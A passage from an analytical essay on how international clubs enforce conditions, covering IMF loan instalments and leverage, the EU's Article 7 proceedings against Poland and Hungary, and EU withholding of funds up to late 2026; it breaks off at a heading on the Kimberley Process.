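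Patrons can also help a borrower when the IMF is setting a loan's conditions. Stone, in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, found that American influence limited those conditions, but only for important countries vulnerable enough to call on that influence. In ordinary cases the IMF's own staff had broad authority. Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a policy brief addressed to the IMF's 2026 review, likewise concludes that countries aligned with Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with less stringent conditions. A borrower with light conditions may meet them all without having changed much.

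### Equal payments and front-loading

The size of each instalment affects the lender's leverage even if it treats every borrower alike. Suppose a loan is worth 100 to a government, after allowing for repayment. The lender pays one instalment on approval and one after each of four reviews. It can pay 20 each time, or front-load the loan by paying 60 on approval and 10 after each review. A breach has a 0.6 chance of ending the programme, in which case the government loses everything still unpaid. Meeting the conditions for each review costs the government 10.

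| Review | Unpaid, equal payments | Leverage | Unpaid, front-loaded | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 48 | 40 | 24 |
| Second | 60 | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| Third | 40 | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Fourth | 20 | 12 | 10 | 6 |

Leverage exceeds the cost of complying at every review if the payments are equal. Front-loading them reduces leverage to 6 at the last review, so the government breaks the conditions at that review.

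The table overstates how well front-loading works because it ignores what the government must do to earn the later payments. A government that looks ahead knows that it will breach at the fourth review and still have a 0.4 chance of receiving the final 10, which is worth 4. At the third review it risks only 10 + 4 = 14, so leverage is 0.6 × 14 = 8.4. This is less than the cost of complying, so it breaches there as well. The same calculation gives leverage of about 9.4 at the second review and 9.7 at the first, both still below the cost of complying, so the government never complies. With equal payments, the same reasoning lowers leverage at the first three reviews to 30, 24 and 18 and leaves it at 12 at the last, so the government still complies throughout.

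Even with equal payments, however, a borrower's powerful patron can reduce the lender's leverage. If the patron halves the chance of a penalty to 0.3, leverage at the last review drops from 12 to 6.

Argentina received about three quarters of its money within four months, although its programme was due to run for four years. Egypt's programme kept more for the end. The Board approved it in December 2022, and in February 2026 the IMF (2026) completed the fifth and sixth reviews together and released $2 billion. According to The Rio Times' *Egypt Awaits IMF Board Vote on US$2.3B* (2026), about $1.5 billion still depended on the eighth and final review that November, as did up to $0.8 billion from a companion loan. Together these made up almost a quarter of the $9.6 billion Egypt could receive in total. By 25 November, three weeks before the programme was due to expire, the Board had not yet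 voted.

When IMF staff announced their agreement on the final review, they welcomed the stock-market listing of Banque du Caire, a state-owned bank. A government with that much money outstanding has a reason to complete difficult sales of state assets, though the timing does not prove that the loan caused this sale.

Front-loading is useful because a country that is running out of foreign currency may need most of the money at once. Equal payments could arrive after the collapse that the loan was meant to prevent. A lender that must pay early can at least demand more prior actions while it still holds the whole loan. It can also tie some payments to reforms instead of dates. A 2002 IMF paper discussed "floating tranches", which the lender releases whenever the borrower completes a particular reform. This spares a slow government from needing a waiver but also removes its deadline.

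### Reforms on paper

The IMF's latest review of its conditions, published in 2026, covers 132 lending arrangements between 2018 and 2024. Geo News' *Making stabilisation last* (2026) reports that borrowers met more than 80 per cent of structural conditions, on time or late. But only 27 per cent of reform sequences, in which each reform was meant to build on the last, grew deeper at each step. Conditions on trade and state-owned companies often received little follow-up after governments first met them.

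The difference between these figures matters more than the high compliance rate. A government that wants its next payment has a strong reason to do what the condition literally requires, and IMF staff who want the programme to continue have little reason to ask for more. Pakistan, for example, had to obtain 500,000 new income tax returns showing that tax was due. It reported 557,000, but its overall tax revenue was 611 billion rupees below target by the end of March 2026. Geo News points out that a filed return proves that someone has entered the tax system, but not that the state has collected the money.

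Outcome targets can also lead governments to comply in ways the lender did not want. When revenue falls short, governments often meet their budget targets by cutting spending, usually starting with development. The country then meets the agreed deficit but may have given up investment that would have helped it repay.

The IMF accepts some of this criticism. In a 2024 guidance note, it tells staff to make economic forecasts more realistic, plan for things going wrong, improve the depth and implementation of structural conditions, and strengthen "ownership", meaning the government's own commitment to the reforms. Boston University's brief goes further and recommends slower budget cuts. Such changes would lower C, the cost of complying, and probably reduce the need for waivers, since a lender that sets impossible targets must either forgive missed targets or end the programme.

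### After the last payment

Paying in instalments gives the IMF no leverage after the final payment. Zambia completed its programme with a budget surplus of 3.1 per cent of national income, before interest payments, in 2025. According to Zambia Is Back's *IMF Staff Concludes Visit to Zambia*, IMF staff then projected that the surplus would shrink to 1.1 per cent in 2026 unless the government acted. They blamed the war in the Middle East, pre-election spending and overruns at the state food reserve agency. The war would have hurt the budget under any programme, but a pending payment might have restrained the pre-election spending.

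The IMF continues to monitor some countries after lending ends, much as the European Commission monitored Bulgaria and Romania after they joined the EU. In Angola, the IMF (2026) found that favourable conditions abroad had slowed the reforms the country needed to depend less on oil. Because its lending to Angola had ended, the IMF could report the problem but could not withhold an instalment in response.

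A new loan can restore some leverage, and Zambia was already discussing one. A club can also avoid a last instalment by choosing a benefit that recurs, such as yearly EU funds or rented computing power. Both approaches work only if the member still needs what the club provides. Angola's access to financial markets had improved, for example, which made it easier for the government to borrow from lenders that require no reforms.

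## Deciding who can declare a breach: Article 7 of the EU treaty

The IMF can stop a payment without first voting on whether a borrower broke its terms, because the borrower either reaches its reserves target or misses it. No single number measures whether a government still respects democracy or the rule of law, so somebody has to judge. A club's breach clause sets out what counts as a violation, who decides that one has occurred, and by what majority. The EU's breach clause for its basic values is Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union. EU institutions have opened proceedings under it twice, against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, and neither case came to a vote on sanctions.

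### Three decisions and no expulsion

The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, shares the decisions with the European Council, made up of their presidents and prime ministers. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* sets out three stages.

| Finding or penalty | Who can propose it | Who decides | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear risk of a serious breach | A third of the member states, the Parliament or the Commission | The Council | Four fifths (21 of 26) |
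| Serious and persistent breach | A third of the member states or the Commission | The European Council | Unanimity |
| Suspension of certain rights, including votes in the Council | Follows from a finding of serious and persistent breach | The Council | Qualified majority: 72 per cent of the other states (19 of 26), with 65 per cent of their population |

Both findings also need the European Parliament's consent. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) requires two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members. The accused state does not vote in either Council, which leaves 26 of the EU's 27 member states.

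An abstention does not prevent a unanimous finding of serious breach, but it has the same effect as a vote against a finding of clear risk, which needs the support of four fifths of the other members. Governments that would rather not take sides can therefore stop a case at the clear-risk stage, even though that stage looks easier. Article 7 also sets no deadline, so the Council can hold hearings for years without voting.

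EU members can suspend a state but not expel it, because the EU has no expulsion clause. According to the Council of the EU's *Article 7 procedures*, the obligations of membership remain binding during suspension. A suspended government would have to obey EU laws that it had no vote in making, but it could stay in the EU for as long as it liked.

Member states added the clear-risk stage to Article 7 later than the rest, after a dispute over Austria. In February 2000 the centre-right People's Party formed a government there with the far-right Freedom Party. Article 7 then covered only a serious and persistent breach, and the new government had not had time to commit one. The other fourteen members acted outside the treaty instead. They broke off bilateral political contacts with Austria and stopped supporting Austrian candidates for posts in international organisations.

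The fourteen had no agreed procedure for hearing Austria's side or for ending the measures. That September a panel of three, including the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, reported that the measures had stirred up nationalist feeling and would become counterproductive if they continued. It recommended adding prevention and monitoring to Article 7. The fourteen lifted the measures within days. The Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, added the clear-risk stage, which appears in EUR-Lex's *Treaty on European Union (consolidated version)* (2006). This stage let the members act on a warning sign once they had heard the accused government.

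### The voting arithmetic

Suppose that each of the 26 voting states has a 10 per cent chance of objecting, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them agree is 0.9²⁶, or about 6 per cent. A four-fifths majority allows up to five objections, and the chance of five or fewer is about 96 per cent.

| Chance that each state objects | Chance of unanimity | Chance of a four-fifths majority |
|---|---|---|
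| 5% | 26% | over 99% |
| 10% | 6% | 96% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 58% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 16% |

For unanimity to be more likely than not, each state's chance of objecting would have to be below about 2.6 per cent. A four-fifths majority requires less agreement, but the Council never reached one on Hungary. Pőcze (2026) writes in *The EU vs Hungary* that the Council could not reach four fifths even for recommendations, which carry no penalty.

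The simple calculation misleads partly because some objections are certain. EUobserver reported that Poland and Hungary had each pledged to veto any punishment of the other. One certain objector reduces the chance of unanimity to zero, but if the other 25 states still object independently, the chance of a four-fifths majority falls only from 96 to 90 per cent. The pact therefore explains why the process never reached sanctions, but not why the Council failed to find a clear risk. That failure required at least six governments to be unwilling to vote in favour.

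Governments also share reasons for reluctance, so many can be reluctant at once. Hugo Brady of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, said in its *Brussels poised to step up action on Hungary* (2012) that governments feared becoming targets of the same procedure later. JURIST's *EU dispatch European Parliament urges Council to determine whether Hungary has breached* (2024) adds that they avoid shaming a partner whose support they may need on other matters.

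Suppose that in three cases out of four the mood is favourable and each state has a 2 per cent chance of objecting, while in the fourth the mood is hostile and the chance is 34 per cent. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance of unanimity is now about 44 per cent and that of a four-fifths majority about 77 per cent. Shared moods therefore make unanimity more likely, and a four-fifths majority less likely, than in the simple calculation. A lower threshold protects well against one stubborn ally but much less well against a fear that most members share.

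### Poland, 2017 to 2024

The Commission opened the Polish case in December 2017 because it thought the Law and Justice government was undermining the independence of the courts. Ministers heard Poland's defence for a third time a year later. Agence Europe's *Article 7 procedure against Poland, set to continue after a further hearing* reports that they made no decision on what to do next. A hearing in June 2021 lasted about two hours, according to a Council report in Statewatch's *EU rule of law reports of Council hearings of Hungary and Poland*. In May 2023 ministers were still holding hearings on both Poland and Hungary, in what Agence Europe counted as the sixth round.

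Poland and Hungary could protect each other because the treaty excludes a state only from the vote on its own case. Barring states under proceedings from voting on each other's cases would have prevented this, but it would also let accusers open a weak case against a country just to remove its vote.

The case ended after Polish voters replaced the government. Donald Tusk became prime minister in December 2023 and began reforms, and in May 2024 the Commission concluded that there was no longer a clear risk. Hungary was the only member to object, according to Notes from Poland's *EU to end rule of law proceedings against Poland despite Hungarian opposition* (2024). The objection made no difference because the Commission could withdraw its own proposal without a vote by the member states, which a finding against Poland would have required.

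### Hungary, 2018 to 2026

The European Parliament opened the Hungarian case on 12 September 2018 by adopting a report by the Dutch member Judith Sargentini on the courts, corruption, press freedom and other concerns. The vote was 448 to 197, with 48 abstentions, according to Budapest Business Journal's *CJEU dismisses Hungary's Article 7 challenge*. Adoption required a two-thirds majority. The report received 69 per cent of the votes for and against, but would have received less than 65 per cent if abstentions had been included. Hungary challenged the count in court, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2021) dismissed its case.

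The Council moved slowly. In 2019 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) complained that it had repeatedly failed to put their proposal on its agenda (European Parliament, *Council strongly criticised over failing to act to protect EU values*). More than a year passed before ministers discussed the substance, according to *EU Ministers Must Commit to Upholding EU Principles in Hungary*, a statement by the international human rights federation FIDH. At the second hearing, in December 2019, a Hungarian government spokesman broke protocol by tweeting from the room (EUobserver, *Hungary quizzed over EU rules amid twitter row*). The hearing of May 2022 lasted about two and a half hours (Council of the EU, *Values of the Union*, 2022).

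The pace also depended on which member state chaired the meetings as holder of the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months. Coman and Thinus show that some presidencies gave the procedure more emphasis than others. Hungary held the presidency in the second half of 2024. European Movement Ireland's *Just the Facts Article 7 and Hungary's voting rights in the EU* (2025) reports that the eighth hearing took place in May 2025. That November, Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner responsible for the rule of law, told the Parliament that after nine hearings there was no progress on most of the Commission's concerns (XpatLoop's *EC Still Shares Concerns that Triggered Article 7 Procedure Against Hungary* (2025)).

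Party loyalty had protected the government before the case began. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that is the largest in the Parliament. Pőcze argues that the EPP shielded Orbán for about a decade because his MEPs helped it stay dominant. In 2013 a report by the MEP Rui Tavares asked the Parliament's leaders to consider Article 7, but the Parliament did not use it for another five years. The EPP suspended Fidesz in 2019, after Orbán had attacked its leaders personally, and Fidesz left in 2021. By then Poland's government was ready to block a unanimous finding, and Slovakia's government, under Robert Fico, later took over that role.

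The European Parliament's *Hungary’s rule of law crisis is deepening, Civil Liberties Committee MEPs warn* describes the committee's 51 to 21 vote in November 2025 for a report calling for a move to sanctions. But the Parliament can start only the clear-risk stage. The Commission could have proposed a finding of serious breach, and Pőcze thinks it should have. She argues that losing his vote would have deprived Orbán of the vetoes on which his influence in Europe rested, and would have hurt ordinary Hungarians less than losing EU money did. She is probably right about the size of that penalty, but Slovakia could still have blocked it. At most, a formal proposal would have forced Hungary's protectors to defend it openly.

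### After the election of April 2026

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 after sixteen years in office. His successor, Péter Magyar, leads the Tisza party, which belongs to the EPP. In June Magyar announced that he and Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, had agreed that the case should end by the autumn. But Metsola said the Parliament was still assessing whether there were grounds to close it (bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* (2026)).

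Unlike in Poland's case, the Commission could not end the procedure against Hungary itself. In October McGrath pointed out that only the Parliament, which had opened the case, or the Council could do so, according to Європейська правда's *У Єврокомісії нагадали, що не можуть самі зняти процедуру проти Угорщини* (2026). Ministers discussed Hungary on 13 October, with no decision on the agenda. Világgazdaság's *Brüsszel Magyarországra küldi a tényfeltáró bizottságát* (2026) reports that the Parliament planned to send a fact-finding mission to Hungary at the end of that month.

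Closing the case takes a two-thirds majority in the Parliament. Genovese (2026), in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*, puts this at 480 of the 719 members, but the treaty requires two thirds of the votes *cast*, so 480 would be necessary only if every member voted for or against. The EPP has 184 members, and the three groups to its right, which always opposed the procedure, have almost 200. Together they could supply about 380 votes, enough to close the case if no more than 190 members voted against. The Socialists and the liberals could therefore let the motion pass by abstaining rather than voting for it.

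The Parliament debated the question on 24 November 2026. McGrath praised the new government for ending Orbán's rule by decree and joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. HírTV's *Brüsszel dicséri a reformokat, a Patrióták jogsértéseket emlegetnek* (2026) reports that the Commission still saw work to do on judicial independence, civil society and the media. The Croatian news site tportal reports that Hungary had changed more than a hundred laws by November.

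Tomas Tobé, a Swedish EPP member, called for the case to end. ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (2026) reports that the liberal Sophie Wilmès suggested reconsidering it, to send an encouraging message but "not a blank cheque". A year earlier she had wanted the EU to declare a serious and persistent breach and move to sanctions. tportal still counts the liberals, along with the Socialists and Greens, among the groups unlikely to side with the EPP. The Parliament was due to vote in December. HírTV notes that a vote to end the case would not amount to a Council decision, though McGrath said the Council would take the vote into account.

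### Whether to close the case now

The EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* argues that Hungary no longer breaches the EU's values, so proceedings over past violations should end. This fits the treaty, since the test at this stage is whether a clear risk exists now. The Commission also set a precedent by closing the Polish case about five months after Tusk took office. If Hungary changes a hundred laws and remains under proceedings, the next accused government may see little reason to reform.

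But the reforms are incomplete. Tineke Strik, the Dutch Green MEP in charge of the case, has a checklist that includes repealing a law restricting children's access to material about homosexuality and gender transition. When Genovese reported on the plans in early September, the government had not repealed that law or announced that it would. Eight Hungarian civil society organisations welcomed the changes in October but asked for further measures. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian Socialist, said in the debate that what happened in her country could happen again.

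Closing the case would probably do little to reduce the EU's leverage over Magyar. Sanctions were never likely, and the EU's frozen funds depend on separate conditions that would remain in force. The greater risk is to later cases. The liberal MEP Sandro Gozi told Genovese that ending the procedure without real changes would make it look like "just a political decision". The likely majority would add to that impression, because the EPP would vote to recognise reform while the groups to its right would vote to end a case they never considered legitimate. The Parliament could reduce the problem by publishing its verdict on every item of Strik's checklist before it votes.

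### Did Article 7 fail?

Article 7 failed as a means of suspending a member's rights. In the inequality, p was close to zero, and both accused governments could see that. Brady had called the clause a tool "to intimidate but never to be used", but a threat can hardly intimidate anyone if everyone expects it to stay unused.

Defenders of Article 7 can still argue that the proceedings produced information and stigmatised the accused. Hadja Lahbib, Belgium's foreign minister, took roughly this view when she chaired the June 2024 hearing. IEU Monitoring (2024) quotes her as saying that Article 7 allowed ministers to address their concerns and should stay on the agenda until Hungary had resolved them. Successive reports by MEPs assembled a lot of evidence, although Pőcze finds that the Commission mostly failed to follow it up until much later. But the Parliament did not need Article 7 to produce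 such reports, as Tavares had shown in 2013. The procedure only added an obligation for Hungary to answer other governments in person, at hearings that lasted a few hours each.

The evidence for stigma is mixed. Magyar wanted to end the procedure within months, which suggests that it was embarrassing, but he also wanted to show that relations with the EU had recovered and to unlock its money. The stigma may have helped Orbán. Pőcze describes how he presented criticism from Brussels as an attack on the nation from which only he could protect it, and he won another election in 2022 while the case was open. Changes of government led the Commission to close the Polish case and the Parliament to consider closing the Hungarian one. Nobody can say how much the proceedings influenced Polish or Hungarian voters, because both countries also had EU funds frozen, and Dobrev herself attributes Orbán's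 fall to the money.

Fidesz has always maintained that the whole procedure was political. Its MEP Kinga Gál called it a "political witch-hunt" in 2025 (The European Conservative's *EU Parliament Condemns Hungary for Protecting Its National Sovereignty*) and a form of blackmail in the 2026 debate. Her colleague Csaba Dömötör told a conservative newspaper that the discussion about closing the case proves that EU institutions used rule-of-law tools only to apply political pressure (Magyar Nemzet's *Véletlenül sem a demokráciáról szólt* (2026)). Patryk Jaki, a Polish conservative, cited the Magyar government's proposed constitutional amendment to cut short the president's term, and said the EU had frozen Poland's funds over similar measures (Magyar Nemzet's *Orbán Viktor politikáját is példaként említette, amikor nekiment Brüsszelnek az osztrák képviselő* (2026)).

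Fidesz is right that party interest influenced the timing, but for years that interest worked in its favour. Selective enforcement also does not show that the accusations were false. The EU's Court of Justice, where party groups have no vote, found that Hungary had broken EU law in its treatment of foreign-funded civil society groups, a university, asylum seekers and an opposition radio station.

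The Court's record suggests that a breach clause could be improved by letting judges or an independent panel decide whether a breach has occurred, and leaving only the penalty to the members. Friendly governments could still refuse to punish an ally, but they could no longer prevent the finding. A deadline would also help, because governments that preferred to abstain or postpone would have to do so on the record. Members could also require a majority to stop a penalty instead of to start one. Such a clause would be hard to adopt, because it would need the agreement of the governments Brady described, which worry about becoming its next target.

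## Withholding money from a member: Hungary and Poland

Hungary and Poland could each block the suspension of the other's voting rights under Article 7, but neither could block the withholding of the other's EU money, because no decision to withhold it requires unanimity. The European Commission and the Court of Justice can take some of these decisions without a vote by the member states. At the peak, the EU was holding back €137 billion from Poland and more than €30 billion from Hungary. The largest releases came in 2024 and 2026, each time after voters had replaced the government, so it is hard to tell what withholding the money achieved.

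### Four ways to withhold money

Most of the disputed money came from cohesion funds, which pay for development in the EU's poorer regions, and from the recovery fund. The recovery fund, formally the Recovery and Resilience Facility, provides grants and loans that the EU financed by borrowing jointly after the Covid-19 pandemic.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who decides | What releases the money |
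|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionality regulation of 2020 | Breaches of the rule of law that put the EU budget at risk | The Council, by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission | A Council vote, once the state has removed the risk |
| Conditions on cohesion funds | Failure to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, among other conditions | The Commission | The Commission's finding that the state meets the condition |
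| Recovery fund milestones | Failure to complete agreed reforms and investments | The Commission, after hearing a committee of national officials | Completion of the milestones by a fixed date |
| Daily fines | Failure to obey a Court judgment | The Court, at the Commission's request | Compliance stops the fine but does not refund it |

A qualified majority under the regulation is 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27), representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a decision takes at least four states, so two governments cannot do it alone. Hungary and Poland managed only to delay the regulation. In December 2020 EU leaders suggested that nobody would use it until the Court had ruled on its legality, according to a legal note on *Case C-156/21 Hung. v. Eur. Parl. & Council*. The two governments sued in March 2021. BusinessNow.mt reported that the Court dismissed both challenges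 in February 2022 and that the European Parliament called for the regulation to be applied swiftly. The Council first applied it in December 2022, almost two years after it took effect.

The regulation is narrower than Article 7 because it covers only breaches that threaten EU money. In Hungary the threat was corruption, especially in public contracts. Hungary agreed to 17 remedial measures but had failed to implement central parts of them by the 19 November 2022 deadline, according to a Commission statement reposted by IEU Monitoring. The Commission doubted in particular that Hungary's new anti-corruption body, the Integrity Authority, would be effective.

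The conditions on cohesion funds cover more of domestic policy. In 2022 the Commission objected to Hungary's record on judicial independence, academic freedom and asylum, and to its "child protection" law on homosexuality and gender transition. The Commission alone judges whether a government has corrected such failings, so it can act without support in the Council, but it also takes all the blame if it releases the money too early.

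Hungary had to reach all 27 "super-milestones" in its recovery plan before it could receive any regular payment. According to IEU Monitoring, four of them matched the Charter conditions on judicial independence and 21 matched the remedial measures under the regulation. A single reform could therefore count towards money from several sources. The IMF can waive a missed target, but EU officials told DW that Hungary would get nothing if it failed on any super-milestone.

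The daily fines put much less money at stake. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day it disobeyed an earlier ruling on asylum (McCarthy 2026, *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*). By the April 2026 election, the daily fines had reached about €670 million. Yet a full year of them came to less than 0.2 per cent of Hungary's national income, and Orbán's government let them accumulate.

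### What Hungary lost and recovered

| Date | Event | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Council suspends cohesion money under the regulation | €6.3 billion |
| December 2022 | Council approves Hungary's recovery plan, with payment blocked until Hungary reaches the super-milestones | €5.8 billion, later €10.4 billion |
| December 2023 | Commission accepts Hungary's judicial reform and restores access to cohesion money | About €10.2 billion |
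| End of 2024 | Suspended cohesion money lapses | About €1 billion lost |
| End of 2025 | More cohesion money lapses | About €1 billion lost |
| 29 May 2026 | Magyar and the Commission agree on conditions for release | €16.4 billion |
| 31 August 2026 | Deadline for recovery fund reforms | None of the €10 billion paid yet |
| 13 October 2026 | Council ends its suspension | €4.2 billion freed |
| 20 November 2026 | Commission accepts 126 of 127 milestones | Nearly all of the €10 billion due by 31 December |

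Reported totals differ partly because they count different instruments. Euronews (2023) put the frozen cohesion money at €22 billion, including the sum the Council suspended. Adding the €10.4 billion recovery plan, then subtracting the December 2023 release and an unconditional advance of €920 million, leaves about €21 billion, which matches the figure the Commission gave after the release.

Frozen money can be lost for good if it is not released by a deadline. Hungary lost about €1 billion in cohesion funds at the end of 2024 and another €1 billion a year later, according to *Hungary after Orbán* (Maurice 2026), a brief from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. These losses roughly account for the gap between the €6.3 billion the Council suspended and the €4.2 billion it freed. Magyar puts the loss under his predecessor at €3 billion and wants to recover it (Daily News Hungary).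 An approaching deadline adds to the pressure to reform, but money that has lapsed is no longer an incentive.

Some of the money is loans, which are worth less to Hungary than grants because it must repay them. In November 2023 the Commission divided the recovery plan into €6.5 billion of grants and €3.9 billion of loans (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission endorses Hungary's €4.6 billion REPowerEU chapter*). Bonini (2026), in *The EU releases €16.4 billion for Hungary*, divides the May 2026 package into €12.9 billion of "guarantees", apparently meaning grants, and €3.5 billion of loans. The €12.9 billion would be consistent with recovery grants staying at €6.5 billion, since the package also included €4.2 billion of cohesion money and €2.2 billion tied to academic freedom. If so, the small cut to the recovery plan came entirely out of the loans.

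The May agreement did not release any money. A senior official told journalists that the two sides had agreed only on conditions. Bonini (2026), in *Hungary*, expected the €10 billion by the end of August, but that was the deadline for finishing the reforms. Hungary filed its request on 30 September. The one milestone it only partly met was an interim report on the effectiveness of its tax rules (The Brussels Times, *Hungary's €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*). An official expected this to cost Hungary very little (Gândul, *Comisia Europeană a aprobat deblocarea celor 10 miliarde de euro din PNRR*). The Commission still needed a favourable opinion from the committee of national officials before it could pay (Infostart, *Többezer milliárd forintot fizet ki Magyarországnak még idén Brüsszel*, 2026).

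### Poland's earlier release

The Commission released Poland's €137 billion in 2024 largely on the basis of promises. Tusk's new government had presented an action plan, and the previous Law and Justice government had already made some changes. Maurice argues that the Commission acted too early and set up no way to respond if reform stalled. By April 2026 Poland had not fully carried out the plan. A judicial council that the EU's Court considers unlawfully established continued to oversee the appointment of judges, and about a third of serving judges had been appointed through it.

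It is less clear that holding the money back would have helped. Tusk lacked the two-thirds majority he needed to change the constitution, and two successive presidents aligned with Law and Justice obstructed his reforms. A freeze would have hurt his government more than the presidents. The Commission might have done better to pay for the reforms that the government could carry out alone and keep the rest of the money until a president agreed to the others.

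### The disputed release of December 2023

The Commission announced the release of €10.2 billion to Hungary hours before EU leaders met to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine. Orbán had threatened to veto the talks but let the decision through. The European Parliament suspects that the Commission "effectively bought Orbán's consent", in the words of Freund (2026), a German Green MEP who helped start the Parliament's lawsuit against the Commission.

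On a related matter, the Hungarian prime minister's political director, Balázs Orbán, had openly linked Hungary's vote on €50 billion of aid for Ukraine to the release of €30 billion in EU money, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023). A diplomat from another member state called this an "unfair request".

The Commission denies that it traded the money. It told the Court in October 2025 that it had to release the funds because Hungary had completed the steps on judicial independence set in advance (Adevărul's *Ungaria riscă să returneze 10 miliarde de euro către UE*). It has also said that it assessed the reforms thoroughly.

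On 12 February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General who advises the Court, proposed that it annul the release. In her view, the Commission had allowed payment before the required laws were in force or applied, and had not explained why it departed from its own conditions. She also found that it had not properly assessed the reforms of Hungary's supreme court and the appointment of constitutional judges, or dealt with later laws that might undo the reforms (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026)). But she rejected the claim that the Commission had misused its powers, because she found too little evidence of an exchange of money for Orbán's vetoes (eucrim's *Spotlight AG*).

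Her opinion does not bind the Court, which had apparently not ruled by late November 2026. If the Court annuls the release, Hungary may have to repay the money. René Repasi, a German MEP and professor of European law, said the Commission could deduct the sum from other payments. Magyar's government would then lose money because Orbán's government had failed to make reforms.

The timing makes a trade plausible, and the Commission's silence about the conditions it relaxed makes it harder to rule out. But Orbán's side had asked for €30 billion and got access to about a third of that, and the Commission may only have brought forward a decision it meant to take anyway. Hungary could bargain because it had lost money but kept its veto. A club that withholds funds from a member should therefore expect that member to demand the money back whenever the others need its vote.

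### Whether the funds became a political weapon

Orbán called the freeze "financial blackmail". McCarthy, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, develops the argument, saying that the conditions gave the EU influence over how the Hungarian state is organised internally and turned Hungary's own EU funds into a tool for rewriting its laws. After the May agreement, Orbán demanded that Magyar publish its full terms, according to The European Conservative's *EU Hands Hungary €16.4 Billion After Magyar's Brussels Reset*.

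The treatment of Poland gives the critics further evidence. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and Tusk belong to the same European party, the EPP, and Maurice writes that von der Leyen had signalled even before the election that she intended to release Poland's money. Maurice, who wants the EU to enforce the rule of law more consistently, shares the critics' concern about favouritism.

The Commission replies that it releases money in return for reforms. Von der Leyen denied any link between Hungary's funds and Ukraine's membership talks when she announced the May package. The courts have upheld the EU's power to impose such conditions. In September 2026 the General Court rejected a challenge by six Hungarian universities to their exclusion from Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe, the EU's student exchange and research programmes. It held that the Council had used its power over the budget,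 not over education (Infostart's *Kekva* (2026)).

McCarthy's objection is weak on public contracts, because the other members help fund the EU budget and have an interest in whether officials steer it to their friends. It is stronger on the child-protection law, which has little to do with how Hungary spends the money, although the Court ruled in April 2026 that the law breaches the EU's basic values. The Commission is easiest to accuse of favouritism when it accepts a plan or an unfinished reform. Its November 2026 decision is easier to defend, because the Commission counted completed milestones and marked down a friendly government over a tax report.

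### Whether the money changed conduct

Orbán's government knew that the penalty was real. About €18 billion was still blocked in April 2026, roughly 9 per cent of annual national income on Maurice's figures. Since p was high and L looked large, the inequality implies that the government should have complied unless C was even larger.

Hungary complied in part by setting up the Integrity Authority and passing the judicial reform, which Telex's *Commission's 2023 decision to unfreeze billions for Hungary should be 'annulled'* (2026) describes as the most valuable of the conditions. Poland's Law and Justice government also made some concessions. The Court began fining Poland €1 million a day in October 2021 over a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland's parliament abolished the chamber the next year, and the Court later halved the fine. But neither government did enough to get most of its money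 released.

A likely reason is that Hungary as a whole bore most of the loss, while complying would have hurt the ruling party. The EU feared that public contracts were channelling its money to businesses close to Orbán (Newsday (2026)). Honest tendering would have hurt those businesses directly, whereas a shortage of EU funds hurt schools, railways and hospitals first. L in the inequality is the government's own loss. Until an election is near, that loss may be much smaller than the sum withheld.

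The freeze may have had more effect through voters. The same Newsday report says the missing money contributed to years of economic stagnation, and Magyar promised to recover it. But he also campaigned against corruption, and voters had many other reasons to want a change after sixteen years of Orbán. Spread over a seven-year budget, €18 billion comes to about 1.3 per cent of national income a year, which is enough to hurt the economy but probably doesn't explain the stagnation alone.

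Earlier elections don't settle the question. Orbán won in April 2022, eight months before the Council suspended any money, although Hungary's recovery plan was already waiting for approval. In Poland, Law and Justice won the most votes in 2023 but lost power because its opponents together had a majority. A better test would be whether support for Fidesz fell further in Hungarian districts that relied heavily on EU projects than in similar districts that did not.

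Once Magyar took office, the money almost certainly affected the pace of reform. He became prime minister on 9 May and agreed terms with von der Leyen twenty days later. The Commission approved his revised recovery plan on 19 June (Zsiros (2026), in *EU Commission approves Hungary's revised €10bn recovery plan*), and by 31 August his government said it had met every condition. Without the deadline, it would have had little reason to hurry so much. His two-thirds majority, an advantage Tusk never had, made this speed possible.

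The money's influence on which reforms Magyar chose is less obvious, because he had promised many of them before the election. McCarthy points out that some of his changes, such as removing the president early, also went beyond the EU's demands.

Before the May agreement, the legal scholars John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele warned the EU not to repeat its haste in Poland, and to pay only once Hungary was applying its new laws (Wahl (2026), in *Hungary*). Maurice recommended releasing the money in phases as Hungary completed verified reforms. But the recovery fund closes at the end of 2026, so the Commission had to pay the fund's €10 billion all at once or not at all. After that payment, the EU will have no recovery money left to withhold if Hungary reverses a reform, though it will still have influence through the next seven-year budget, from which Magyar expects €34 billion to €35 billion.

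The May agreement also left out perhaps €1 billion to €2 billion, which presumably depends on asylum rules and the child-protection law. Magyar's government had not acted decisively on either by August. McCarthy urges the government to keep Orbán's policies because many Hungarian voters support them. If the government changes these laws and then receives the money, that would be better evidence of the EU's leverage than reforms Magyar had already promised. However, the Court's rulings would also have pushed him to act.

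## Cutting a member off from trade: the Kimberley Process

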